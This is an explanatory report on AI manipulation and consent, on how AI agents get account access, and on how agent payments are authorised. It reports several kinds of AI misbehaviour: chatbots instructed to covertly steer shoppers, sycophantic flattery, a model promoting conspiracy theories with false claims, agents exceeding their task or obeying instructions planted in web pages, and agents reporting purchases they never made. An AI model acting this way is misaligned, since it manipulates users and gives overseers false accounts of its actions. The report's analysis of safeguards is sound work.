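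*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) extends the idea of leading someone astray beyond false beliefs. Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to move another person's lever away from what he himself believes is its ideal setting. A charity fundraiser does this by not mentioning that most of the money goes on overheads. A man also does this when he sulks until his friend gives up her turn to choose the restaurant, even though she can see that he is sulking.

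The hard case for Noggle is an advertiser who sincerely believes his own exaggerated, emotional advertisement. Noggle accepts that this advertiser isn't manipulating anyone, just as someone who believes the earth is flat isn't lying when he says so. But a cynical colleague who ran the same advertisement, with the same effect on customers, would count as a manipulator.

Other philosophers focus on what happens in the target's mind. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions", and many describe it as bypassing reason. A subliminal message that made people buy a drink without thinking would be a clear example, if such messages worked. But if bypassing reason means skipping deliberation altogether, hardly anything qualifies, because someone who yields to a guilt trip still thinks about what to do. If it means any influence other than rational argument,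 dressing smartly for a job interview also counts as manipulation.

Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition of manipulation covers both deception and "playing upon a supposed weakness" of the target. It therefore includes emotional blackmail, which the deception account misses. But it is hard to decide what counts as a weakness. Noggle imagines a speaker who vividly describes starving children so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight. If compassion counts as a weakness, the speaker is manipulating the listener, but Noggle reasonably sees this as moral persuasion.

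In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their examples include advertisements targeted at vulnerable teenagers. The definition suits software, which can influence people without their seeing how. It fits guilt trips and peer pressure badly, since the targets usually notice them. Noggle had already made this objection in 1996, noting that a person may know that someone is playing on her emotions and give in anyway.

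### When nobody meant to manipulate

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept of manipulation. The account depends on the manipulator's intentions. This makes it awkward to apply to chatbots, because training on users' ratings can make an assistant sycophantic without anyone at the company wanting that.

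The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several answers to whether software can manipulate people if it has no intentions. One could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and conclude that software never manipulates. Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method reveals reasons to them. A related idea attributes the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it. This idea seems to fit sycophancy best. A company that knows ratings can reward flattery, and trains on them without checking the result, has been careless even if it hoped for honest answers.

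El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, avoid much of this problem by classifying what a model writes. Most of them worked at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. They call an output rationally persuasive if it is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A manipulative output is likely to have the same effect by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making.

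Influence can cause harm through its process or through its outcome. Rational persuasion involves no harmful process but can still end badly. For example, someone might give a carer excellent reasons to cook a nutritious meal for a child who turns out to be allergic to it. Manipulation harms a person's autonomy even when the outcome is good. Examining the process is also more practical, because an auditor can find a false claim of expertise in a transcript without knowing what the user did next. Outcomes also vary from person to person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is underweight.

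El-Sayed and colleagues rank mechanisms of persuasion by their risk of harm to the decision-making process. Deception, lack of transparency and openly manipulative strategies such as fearmongering rank highest. Building rapport, appearing human and changing how choices are presented rank in the middle, and personalisation ranks lowest. The researchers say the ranking is inexact and that giving reasons is hard to separate from manipulation in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite sound medical evidence and shame a client about his body in the same conversation.

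### Three cases where the accounts disagree

The table applies each account to three hypothetical assistants. The first argues for a universal basic income using only true facts, but leaves out the cost. The second recommends a book without mentioning that the publisher paid for the recommendation. The third tells a user that his mediocre business plan is brilliant, which he enjoys hearing.

| Account | True but one-sided argument | Undisclosed sponsor | Enjoyable flattery |
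|---|---|---|---|
| Leading astray (Noggle) | Yes, if someone left out the cost knowing it mattered | Yes, if someone hid the payment knowing it mattered | Only if someone meant the praise to mislead |
| Bypassing reason | No | Unclear, since the buyer still weighs the description | Often |
| Deception or weakness (Rudinow) | Only if meant to deceive | Yes, if it poses as independent advice | Yes, if it plays on his vanity |
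| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Only if it passes for a balanced account | Yes | No, if he recognises it as flattery |
| Mechanism (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Cherry-picking, intermediate risk | Lack of transparency, higher risk | Flattery, intermediate risk |

One-sided arguments are the hardest to classify. A court accepts them from barristers because it knows which side each one represents and hears the other side too. Someone who asks an assistant a neutral question may have neither protection. Leaving out the other side is therefore much more troubling when the assistant appears to be giving a balanced answer than when the user has asked for the best case for one side.

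Nearly every account of manipulation condemns undisclosed sponsorship, but the accounts disagree about sponsorship that is labeled. In the e-book experiment, a "Sponsored" label and a warning made no clear difference to how often people chose the sponsored book. The label is better understood as leaving part of the influence hidden, namely the lukewarm descriptions of the other books. If it had revealed all of the influence, it would have ended the manipulation while leaving most people's choices the same.

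Flattery seems easier to defend when the person enjoys it. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation is often harmless and even valuable, as in courtship, and that a person in full control of her life might well welcome some of it. This is plausible for someone who wants a pep talk before an interview, but less so for the man with the business plan if he is about to borrow $50,000 to carry it out. He may enjoy the praise without wanting it to affect that decision, and he can't prevent that unless he knows the praise is unearned.

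### What valid consent needs

A person may consent to being influenced or to the action that follows, and manipulation during the influence can invalidate consent to the action. Medical ethicists widely hold that a patient's consent to treatment is invalid if the doctor obtained it by manipulation, but they agree much less about which kinds of influence count as manipulation.

Valid consent has five main conditions. The woman with the savings account needs the relevant information, such as the fact that the 4% rate lasts three months. She must understand what it means for her money. She must be free to refuse without an unreasonable penalty. She must consent to something specific, such as moving $6,000 to a named bank today. And she must be able to withdraw her consent, at least until the transfer has gone through. Under the EU's data protection law, consent to the use of personal data must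 similarly be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people can withdraw it at any time.

### Can terms of service cover influence that nobody notices?

Suppose an assistant's terms of service include the sentence "responses may reflect commercial partnerships". A user clicks "I agree", and months later the assistant talks her out of a book she would have liked. The company might say that she consented.

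People can consent to influence they won't notice at the time. Audiences pay magicians to misdirect them. Participants in the eight-week basic income experiment knew they might encounter persuasive content. A man might ask his assistant to get him to exercise more and not to tell him how. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that many people seek out persuasion from coaching and weight-loss services. In each case the person knows roughly what kind of influence to expect and can stop. Noggle might not call the exercise case manipulation, since the assistant would be moving the man's desires towards what he already thinks he should do.

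The sentence about commercial partnerships meets few of these conditions. It doesn't state that the assistant will undersell other products, and most people won't read it. It covers every future conversation, so the user isn't consenting to anything specific. Withdrawing consent is also difficult, because she can't object to steering she never notices. She would need a setting that turns all of it off, and she would need to know that the setting exists.

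The company could write a more precise clause, such as "When you ask for a book, the assistant will praise titles whose publishers pay us and describe the others dully." This would be a much better basis for consent, but it would also help users notice the steering. When people in the British political experiment read a chatbot's actual instructions, its effect on their opinions roughly halved. A company whose technique works only if nobody notices it therefore has a reason to keep its terms vague, and users can't give valid consent to vague terms.

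Disclosure halved the effect but didn't eliminate it. Someone may understand exactly how her assistant will push her, accept that in exchange for a free service, and still be influenced. Her consent could be valid if she had a reasonable alternative. Companies could also reveal the sponsor afterwards, as the e-book researchers did. For example, a shop could name the sponsor at checkout and offer a refund. This would give the buyer a remedy, but her original choice would still be uninformed.

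### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulation when every element in the table below is present. The right-hand column applies these elements to the e-book chatbot that was instructed to hide its intent, as if a shop in the EU had used it on real customers.

| Element of the ban | Applied to the e-book chatbot |
|---|---|
| Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Met |
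| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably met, since it had orders to conceal its intent |
| The objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Arguable; 41% chose a sponsored book, against 27% with neutral descriptions |
| People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Met for some buyers |
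| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Almost certainly not met for a book costing $10 or less |

The European Commission first proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Amendments from the European Parliament led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques. The change matters for chatbots because they influence people mainly through text that people read consciously. The Forum says the ban also applies when nobody intended to manipulate. The Act's words "or the effect" support that reading better than "purposefully" does, so companies and regulators could dispute whether the ban requires intent.

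The harm threshold is the largest restriction. A recital to the Act describes significant harm as a sufficiently important adverse effect on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. An assistant that deceived someone into stopping a necessary medicine could easily meet that threshold. A chatbot that cost a million shoppers $3 each would take $3 million without seriously hurting any of them. However, the text mentions harm to a "group of persons", so one could argue that such losses should be counted together.

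Here the law differs from most philosophical accounts, which hold that manipulation can wrong people without making them worse off. A friend who manipulates a woman into staying away from an abusive partner may do the right thing overall, but helping her honestly would still have been better. Lawmakers have a reason to require more than this kind of wrong before they ban a product, because otherwise almost any emotional advertisement might be illegal.

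The European Commission's guidelines on interpreting the ban treat personalised advertising as acceptable in itself, provided it avoids the prohibited techniques, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Complying with EU data protection and online platform law can also help a company show that it complies with Article 5. The guidelines date from 4 February 2025 and are not binding, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. The Commission issued a formal version, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), on 29 July.

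The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, the Act has allowed fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### What developers tell their models

Developers' own rules have no such harm threshold, but they are promises rather than law. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, rules out using them for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a new version of 29 October 2026 left this prohibition unchanged. The prohibition does not define manipulation, so it is hard to tell whether a shop assistant that undersells some books would violate it.

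It does apply to every product that runs on OpenAI's models. A separate commitment, to be open with people about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, covers only OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT. The company encourages but doesn't require outside developers to follow it. A retailer could therefore build an assistant on an OpenAI model and give it instructions that shoppers never see. The 2025 Spec acknowledges that users may be unaware of a developer's instructions and may have different goals from the developer.

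The October revision also made human agency one of five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. One passage deals with well-meant manipulation. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model may point out that he could regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made.

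Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is more specific about which means are permitted. It says Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate methods, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a warning sign. This approach addresses both Rudinow's concern about exploiting weakness and Susser and colleagues' concern about hidden influence, without condemning every emotional appeal. More broadly, Mowshowitz sees OpenAI as relying on rules of action and Anthropic as relying on character and virtue.

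Models don't always follow such rules. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its released models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) compared models with their developers' published rules of all kinds and found gaps of up to 20%. When researchers allowed it, Claude Opus 4.6 used false claims to promote conspiracy theories, which also falls short of Anthropic's constitution.

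## How does an agent get permission to log in to an account?

An agent can log in with the user's password, work in a browser where the user has already logged in, or use an access token issued by the account provider. A token gives the most control, because it identifies the software, limits what it can do, and can be cancelled without changing the password. But a token usually permits a kind of action, such as making transfers, rather than only the transfer the user asked for. The provider may also restrict or block agents, whatever the user wants. Three of the largest American banks announced restrictions in October 2026, and Amazon has been in court since 2025 trying to block one company's agent.

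### Passwords, open browsers and tokens

If the woman with the savings account gives her agent her password, the bank may notice a login from an unfamiliar computer, but it can't reliably tell the agent from her or from a thief. Banks typically flag and block transactions when customers share passwords with agents, according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). The woman has to change her password to shut the agent out.

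Some companies keep the password hidden from the AI model. Meta says its Muse agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", even though it can use them from secure storage (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). This makes it harder for a malicious web page to trick the agent into revealing the password, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do after logging in.

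An agent that works in the user's own browser doesn't need the password. After a login, the website stores a small file in the browser, and the browser sends it back with every request so that the user stays logged in. Anything that controls the browser can use that login, including the agent built into Perplexity's browser, Comet. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the agent takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. The user's browser still requests every page, so to the shop, the visit looks like an ordinary one from the user's computer.

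Browsers normally send a line of text, the user-agent string, that names the software making the request. An agent could identify itself there, but Perplexity declined to do so, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Ropes & Gray.

| Method | What the provider sees | What the agent can do | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | A login that looks like the user's | Nearly everything she can | Change the password |
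| Logged-in browser | An ordinary visit, unless the agent identifies itself | Nearly everything she can, until the login ends | Switch off the agent, or end the login and log her out too |
| Access token | Which software is making each request | Only the kinds of action in the token's scope | Cancel the token |

With any of these methods, a bank can still require an extra check, such as a code sent to the user's phone, for a large transfer.

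Companies that run their own agents often don't give each one its own token. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. The rest run them on shared keys (45.6%) or a human employee's credentials. If ten agents share one key and a file disappears, nobody can tell from the log which agent deleted it.

### OAuth and the savings transfer

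The usual way to issue access tokens is a standard called OAuth 2.0, which many people have used to connect a calendar or a fitness app to another service. Suppose that the woman's old bank supports it for transfers, which large American banks currently don't for outside agents. The process would go like this:

1. The assistant requests access. It sends her browser to a page on the bank's own website, along with its name and the scopes it wants, here "view accounts" and "make transfers".
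2. She logs in on that page, so the assistant never sees her password.
3. The bank shows a consent screen with the assistant's name and the two scopes, and she presses "Allow".
4. The bank sends her browser back to the assistant with a one-time code. The assistant exchanges the code for an access token by contacting the bank directly, which keeps the token out of the browser, where other software might read it.
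5. The assistant attaches the token to a request to move $6,000. The bank checks that the token is genuine and current and that its scope covers transfers, and then moves the money.
6. The token expires, perhaps after an hour. But the bank may also have issued a refresh token, which the assistant can exchange for new access tokens without asking her. An agent can therefore keep its access for months even if no access token lasts a day.
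7. She revokes the permission on the bank's page of connected apps, and the bank stops issuing new tokens. One that the assistant already holds may work until it expires, if the bank's systems don't check for cancelled tokens.

Revoking access doesn't reverse the transfer or delete anything the assistant has copied. A thief could also use a stolen token, because most are "bearer" tokens, which work for whoever holds them, like a cloakroom ticket.

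Still, this is much better than handing over a password. If the assistant only needs to compare interest rates, she can grant "view accounts" and refuse "make transfers", and the bank will reject any attempt by the assistant to move money.

### Permission to transfer, or permission to transfer $6,000

On the consent screen, the woman gave the assistant permission to make transfers. She wanted it to make only one transfer of $6,000 to one account, but the same token would let it send all $8,000 to a stranger, and the bank would consider the permission valid.

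Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, argue that this mismatch makes OAuth unsuitable for agents. (They are a different team from the one that studied conversations with Claude.) A scope covers an action such as "transfer", whereas a task also specifies an amount and a recipient. They simulated requests that kept the right action but changed the amount or the recipient, and all of them passed a check based on scopes. This result was almost guaranteed, since a scope contains no amount or recipient to compare with the request. But it means that even a check that works correctly won't stop an agent from transferring the wrong amount, or to the wrong recipient, if the agent misreads the task or obeys instructions planted in a web page.

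A spending limit helps by restricting how much the woman can lose in one payment, but it doesn't hold the agent to the amount she approved. If the bank caps each of the agent's payments at $500 and she tells it to pay $100, a payment of $499 is within the limit even though she never agreed to it. Sharma and colleagues call the cap access control, a standing rule that applies to every task, and distinguish it from authorisation, which covers what an agent may do for a user on a particular occasion.

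A bank also can't easily solve the problem by offering narrower scopes. With 20 possible limits and 50 possible recipients, it would need 1,000 different permissions for transfers alone. The user also can't always specify an amount when she gives permission. If she asks an agent to pay a quarter of her balance at one bank into an account at another, the agent has to look up the balance before it can calculate the amount.

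OAuth is also designed for a person who is there to read the consent screen. An agent that works overnight may find that it needs access to another account while the user is asleep. It can wait until the user wakes up, or its developer can avoid the interruption by requesting broad scopes at the start, which makes it easier for the agent to overreach. One extension sends the request to the user's phone instead, but Otsuka and colleagues think this can't keep up with the number of requests that autonomous agents make.

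OAuth works best with a single delegate, but agents often pass work to other agents. Ibrahim and Li give the example of a developer's coding agent that hands part of a task to a ticketing agent. OAuth can represent this handoff only with several nested tokens, whose contents can't be changed after they are issued. If the coding agent simply shares its own token, the service will attribute the ticketing agent's actions to the coding agent.

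### Four proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets a permission include specific values. The bank could then ask, "Allow one transfer of $6,000 to this account?" That would probably be enough for the savings transfer. Sharma and colleagues object that a longer task would need a new permission for every step, and that people who get many detailed requests turn on automatic approval.

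A service may also be unable to tell a user from her agent. On-behalf-of tokens address this by naming both, so the bank's records would show that the assistant made the transfer for the woman. But the names don't show whether she asked for $6,000 or $600. Each time an agent passes work on, the new token should permit no more than the old one, and preferably less.

Sharma and colleagues propose a system, PAuth, that treats the user's task itself as the permission. The user submits the task in ordinary language. At each service involved, a language model translates it into the exact request the service should receive, with formulas in place of any amounts not yet known.

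Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her account at Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank. Chase's system permits one payment to Citi, equal to a quarter of the balance. Citi's system reports a balance of $400 and signs the figure digitally, so Chase's system would detect any change the agent made to it. A payment of $100 to Citi goes through. Chase's system stops a payment of $101, or of $100 to anyone else, and refers it to the user. The agent's permission ends when the task is complete.

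In tests, PAuth allowed all 100 legitimate tasks in banking, shopping, travel and office work, and blocked all 634 improper requests, which had changed amounts, substituted actions or skipped conditions. Of the legitimate tasks, 44 needed at least three requests to a service, so PAuth would have spared users many approvals.

This is an impressive result, but the team built the test itself. One hundred tasks are also too few to rule out occasional false alarms, since a system that wrongly stopped 3% of tasks would still get through 100 without an error about one time in 20. PAuth assumes that the user has reviewed the task carefully and that the task is unambiguous, like "Pay $100 to Bob". People are likely to value agents most for vaguer requests, such as "sort out my savings". Every service also needs a language model and has to receive the task, so a bank could learn more about a customer's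 plans than it does now. PAuth would also carry out a transfer based on a false interest rate.

Ibrahim and Li propose a delegation record, a continuously updated map of who has passed which powers to whom. Each link in the map can carry conditions, such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "edit proposals but not budgets", and the system checks every link whenever an agent makes a request. The user can withdraw one link and can trace an action back through several agents. Ibrahim and Li prove mathematically that the system enforces the recorded terms, but someone still has to choose those terms. If the agents belong to different companies, the companies would also have to agree on a record they all trust.

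| Remedy | What it adds | What it leaves unsolved | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich Authorization Requests | Amounts and recipients in the permission | Long tasks, and amounts not yet known | Published extension to OAuth |
| On-behalf-of tokens | The names of both user and agent | Whether the action matches the task | Token format exists; proposals for AI agents |
| Task-specific permission (PAuth) | A check of each request against the task | Vague tasks, bad advice, privacy | Research prototype |
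| Delegation records | A traceable chain with conditions | Who sets the terms, and who keeps the record | Research prototype |

Agents mostly use ordinary OAuth. The Model Context Protocol, a widely adopted way of connecting agents to other software, requires a newer version, OAuth 2.1. Ibrahim and Li point out that this version protects the exchange of tokens better but treats delegation and scopes the same way as the older one. In their April 2026 survey, Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of agents. Payments have a partial remedy, a signed mandate that records what the buyer authorised.

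### The user's permission and the site's

These remedies make the user's permission clearer, but she doesn't own the bank's or Amazon's computers. Even if she lets an agent use her account, the company that runs the account may forbid it. Amazon's case against Perplexity is about this conflict.

Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the Amazon store, but Perplexity went ahead. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity for computer fraud, alleging that it failed to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The federal act forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation.

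On 9 March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. It found that Perplexity probably lacked authorisation because Amazon hadn't given any, even if users had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The appeals court paused the ban eight days later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports, so it never took effect.

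On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the injunction. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges read as referring to a person, and they regarded Comet's agent as a tool. Because the contact with Amazon came from the user's browser and never from Perplexity's servers, they concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals merely for using an AI browser.

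The ruling rests on the court's finding that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, not on a decision that a user's permission overrides a site's refusal. In 2016 the same court had ruled against Power Ventures, a company that sent messages through Facebook accounts with the users' consent after Facebook had told it to stop. The judges treated that case as different and left the earlier ruling in place. Ropes & Gray warn that an agent that contacts a site from its developer's own servers might be treated differently. That could matter for OpenAI's dots, which run on computers in the cloud.

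On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports the latest ruling, on 10 September, in which the court again rejected Amazon's attempt to keep Perplexity out. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on how Comet works, so a court might rule differently if the appeals court was given a wrong description of it.

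Amazon could still get what it wants through contract law, because the August ruling expressly left it free to enforce its terms of service. LinkedIn has won this way before. In 2022, the data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn pages probably wasn't hacking. But hiQ then lost on LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

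A company can also block an agent without going to court. Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on 20 September, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product. Shoppers saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had agreed to. Constantin reports that Amazon objects to Muse because it doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. These are reasonable security concerns, but Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. Those parts help Amazon sell things, and a shopper may be using an agent to avoid them.

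### Why the banks said no

In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citi and Bank of America each said they were restricting outside AI agents' access to customers' accounts (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, though customers can give certain companies read-only access to their data. JPMorgan is keeping agents out until it has built tools to protect customers. Bank of America is limiting agents' access while it works out who is liable for a payment that an AI system authorises, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

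The banks have good security reasons to be wary of agents. A transfer can be hard to reverse, and a bank that receives a correct password can't tell whether the agent is following the customer's wishes or a scammer's. JPMorgan warned that there could be thousands of "rogue agents". Bank of America worried that customers might not be able to trace money an agent had moved.

There is little public evidence of actual harm, however. Dunya News cites an Axios report that some agents had attempted actions that appeared independent of their users' instructions. But Morgan Stanley, which also blocks agents, had seen no rogue ones, according to a person familiar with the matter. The head of the brokerage Charles Schwab, who gets a daily report on how often it has had to block an agent, said the number was "not many", and thinks this is because people aren't using agents that way for their finances.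 One would expect few incidents when few people use agents, so this doesn't show that wider access would be safe.

The banks would also lose a lot of money if agents managed customers' cash well. Albu cites an analysis by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment company, who warned that assistants could automatically move idle cash into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. The average American current account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

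The savings transfer is a small example of what they fear. To match the 4% rate, the woman's old bank would have to pay her $234 more a year. The bank keeps that money as long as she doesn't get round to moving her savings, but an agent would move them for her. The economist added a less self-interested argument, that banks use these cheap deposits to fund loans, so a sudden outflow could affect the wider financial system. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions.

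It is hard to tell how much banks restrict agents to prevent fraud and how much to hold on to deposits, because either motive would lead a bank to let agents read balances but not move money. The motives would be easier to judge if banks still refused an agent that met all their security conditions.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a rule that would force this choice. They compare three arrangements in an economic model. If the site decides which agents to admit, it can protect its systems, but developers have less reason to build good agents because the site can shut them out later. If the user decides, developers have too little reason to prevent harm to the site or to other people. Under the third arrangement, which they favour, a site would have to admit any agent that met verifiable standards, such as explicit permission from the user, easy revocation and records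 that an auditor can check, and could refuse the rest.

Their simulations illustrate the argument but don't measure any real market. The proposal also needs a certifier that both banks and AI companies trust. Until something like it exists, a Citi customer can give an assistant read-only access to her account, which lets it see that her savings earn almost nothing. She has to log in and move the money herself, which gives her another chance to check whether the 4% will last.

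## How does an agent pay, and what shows that the buyer agreed?

An agent can pay with a saved card or with a payment token that works for only one purchase. The best evidence that the buyer agreed is a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the buyer has authorised the agent to purchase. A mandate can show, for example, that someone approved a price limit and a list of acceptable flights, but not that the agent understood the request, chose well or recommended impartially.

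### What the bank can see

When someone books a flight by card, the bank learns the airline, the amount and the date. That is usually enough, because the cardholder chose the flight. When an agent books it, the bank may see what the agent spent but not what the customer authorised. Bankers discussed this problem at a conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). If the customer complains that he asked for a daytime flight, the bank can't tell from its records whether he did.

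Combining several companies' records doesn't solve this. A shop may recognise which company runs an agent without knowing which particular agent placed the order, and the payment service may label the same customer differently. An article in Fortune (2026) points out that even if investigators match all these records and find the transaction, they still need evidence that the user authorised the agent to make it.

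An expert quoted in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* lists four things a bank has to confirm: that it is dealing with the right person, that the right agent is acting for that person, that the agent has permission, and that the customer meant the agent to do what it did. Confirming what the customer meant is much harder than confirming the other three.

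### What the buyer signs before leaving

Suppose a man asks his agent to book a Friday flight from Los Angeles to New York, under $500 and not overnight, and then puts his phone away.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules that lets different companies' software work together, covers this kind of purchase. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and from which card. Each mandate is "open" while it contains only conditions and "closed" once it refers to a specific purchase.

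The mandates rely on digital signatures, which are codes that software calculates from a document using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that document, because changing a single digit in the document makes the check fail.

Before the man leaves, the agent drafts both open mandates and summarizes its interpretation of his request. He reads the conditions on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen run by ordinary software rather than a language model, and approves them with something like a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs the mandates.

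The price limit is easy to write down, but AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is inconsistent about the unit. It defines the maximum in cents, yet one of its examples gives 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. A developer who confused the two could turn a $500 limit into $50,000 or $5.

"Not overnight" is harder. AP2's built-in conditions cover things like the price, the payee, the seller, the payment date and the identification numbers of acceptable items, but not departure times. The agent has three options:

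- It can find suitable daytime flights before the man leaves and list their numbers in the checkout mandate. It then can't buy a better flight that appears an hour later.
- It can use a custom condition, such as "lands before midnight on the day it departs". The airline's software must know how to check it, because AP2 treats any unknown condition as failed.
- It can leave the condition out and simply try to remember it. No other company's software will then enforce it.

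*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide from the law firm Goodwin, advises companies to define an agent's authority precisely, by type of transaction, amount, and merchant or category. This is good advice for terms like price and airline, but the more a request depends on ordinary language, the more of it may be missing from the signed version.

### From the cart to the receipt

Once the man has gone, the purchase proceeds like this:

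1. The agent picks a flight and goes to the airline's checkout. The airline signs a record of the flight and its price.
2. The agent signs two closed mandates for this flight with its own key. The open mandates name that key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without it.
3. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the company that holds the man's card details, such as a digital wallet. The wallet checks the amount and the payee against his limits, may consult the card network, and issues a token for this purchase.
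4. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the airline. The airline checks that the flight is the one it offered and that it meets the man's conditions.
5. The airline's payment processor checks the payment mandates, and the transaction goes through the card network to the bank, which approves or declines it.
6. The airline signs a receipt for the order, and the processor signs one for the payment.

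A hash, a short code calculated from the airline's signed checkout, links the two kinds of mandate. It lets the wallet confirm that the payment belongs to a particular checkout without revealing what was in it.

| Company | What it receives | What it can learn about the man's request |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | Checkout mandates and the payment token | The conditions that apply to this flight |
| Wallet | Payment mandates and the payment receipt | His price limit and permitted payees |
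| Card network | The payment mandate, if the wallet shares it | The same, at most |
| Bank | The transaction, perhaps with a signal that an agent was involved and the payment mandate | His price limit, at most |

This protects his privacy, since his bank doesn't need to know when he likes to fly, but it also means the bank still can't see the condition he is most likely to complain about. In a dispute, someone can collect and compare the mandates and receipts, but the specification leaves others to decide who must keep them, for how long, and how a bank obtains them.

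The receipts do help with one kind of error. American Banker quotes someone asking what happens if an agent says it has bought a plane ticket but has only hallucinated the purchase. A real purchase comes with an order receipt signed by the airline, and the agent can't forge that signature. The man's app could check for the receipt instead of relying on the agent's report.

AP2 gives less protection against buying twice. Flights at $480 and $495 each fit within a $500 limit, so an agent that booked both would spend $975. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless the seller or wallet has rejected its previous attempt. But this rule applies mainly to the agent's own software. Wallets and card networks may block the second purchase, but they don't have to. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter design from their company, ChainIT. It sets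 money aside from the limit before authorising a payment, so two simultaneous requests can't both spend the same $500.

### When the buyer confirms at checkout

If the man is still there, he needs no open mandates. The airline signs the checkout, and the trusted surface shows him the actual flight and price, so he can see that it leaves at 10:30 p.m. and refuse it. His approval produces closed mandates for that flight alone.

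His approval of the flight itself is much stronger evidence of agreement than approval of conditions that the agent later interpreted. AP2 notes that an ordinary online checkout can often serve the same purpose, so mandates matter most when the buyer is away. But confirmation can lead to approval fatigue, where people who see many confirmation screens stop reading them.

A purchase can also switch from one kind to the other. If the airline's software doesn't recognise the condition "lands before midnight", it can return an error that requires the man to come back and approve a particular flight. This is a sensible fallback, but the fare may expire before he responds.

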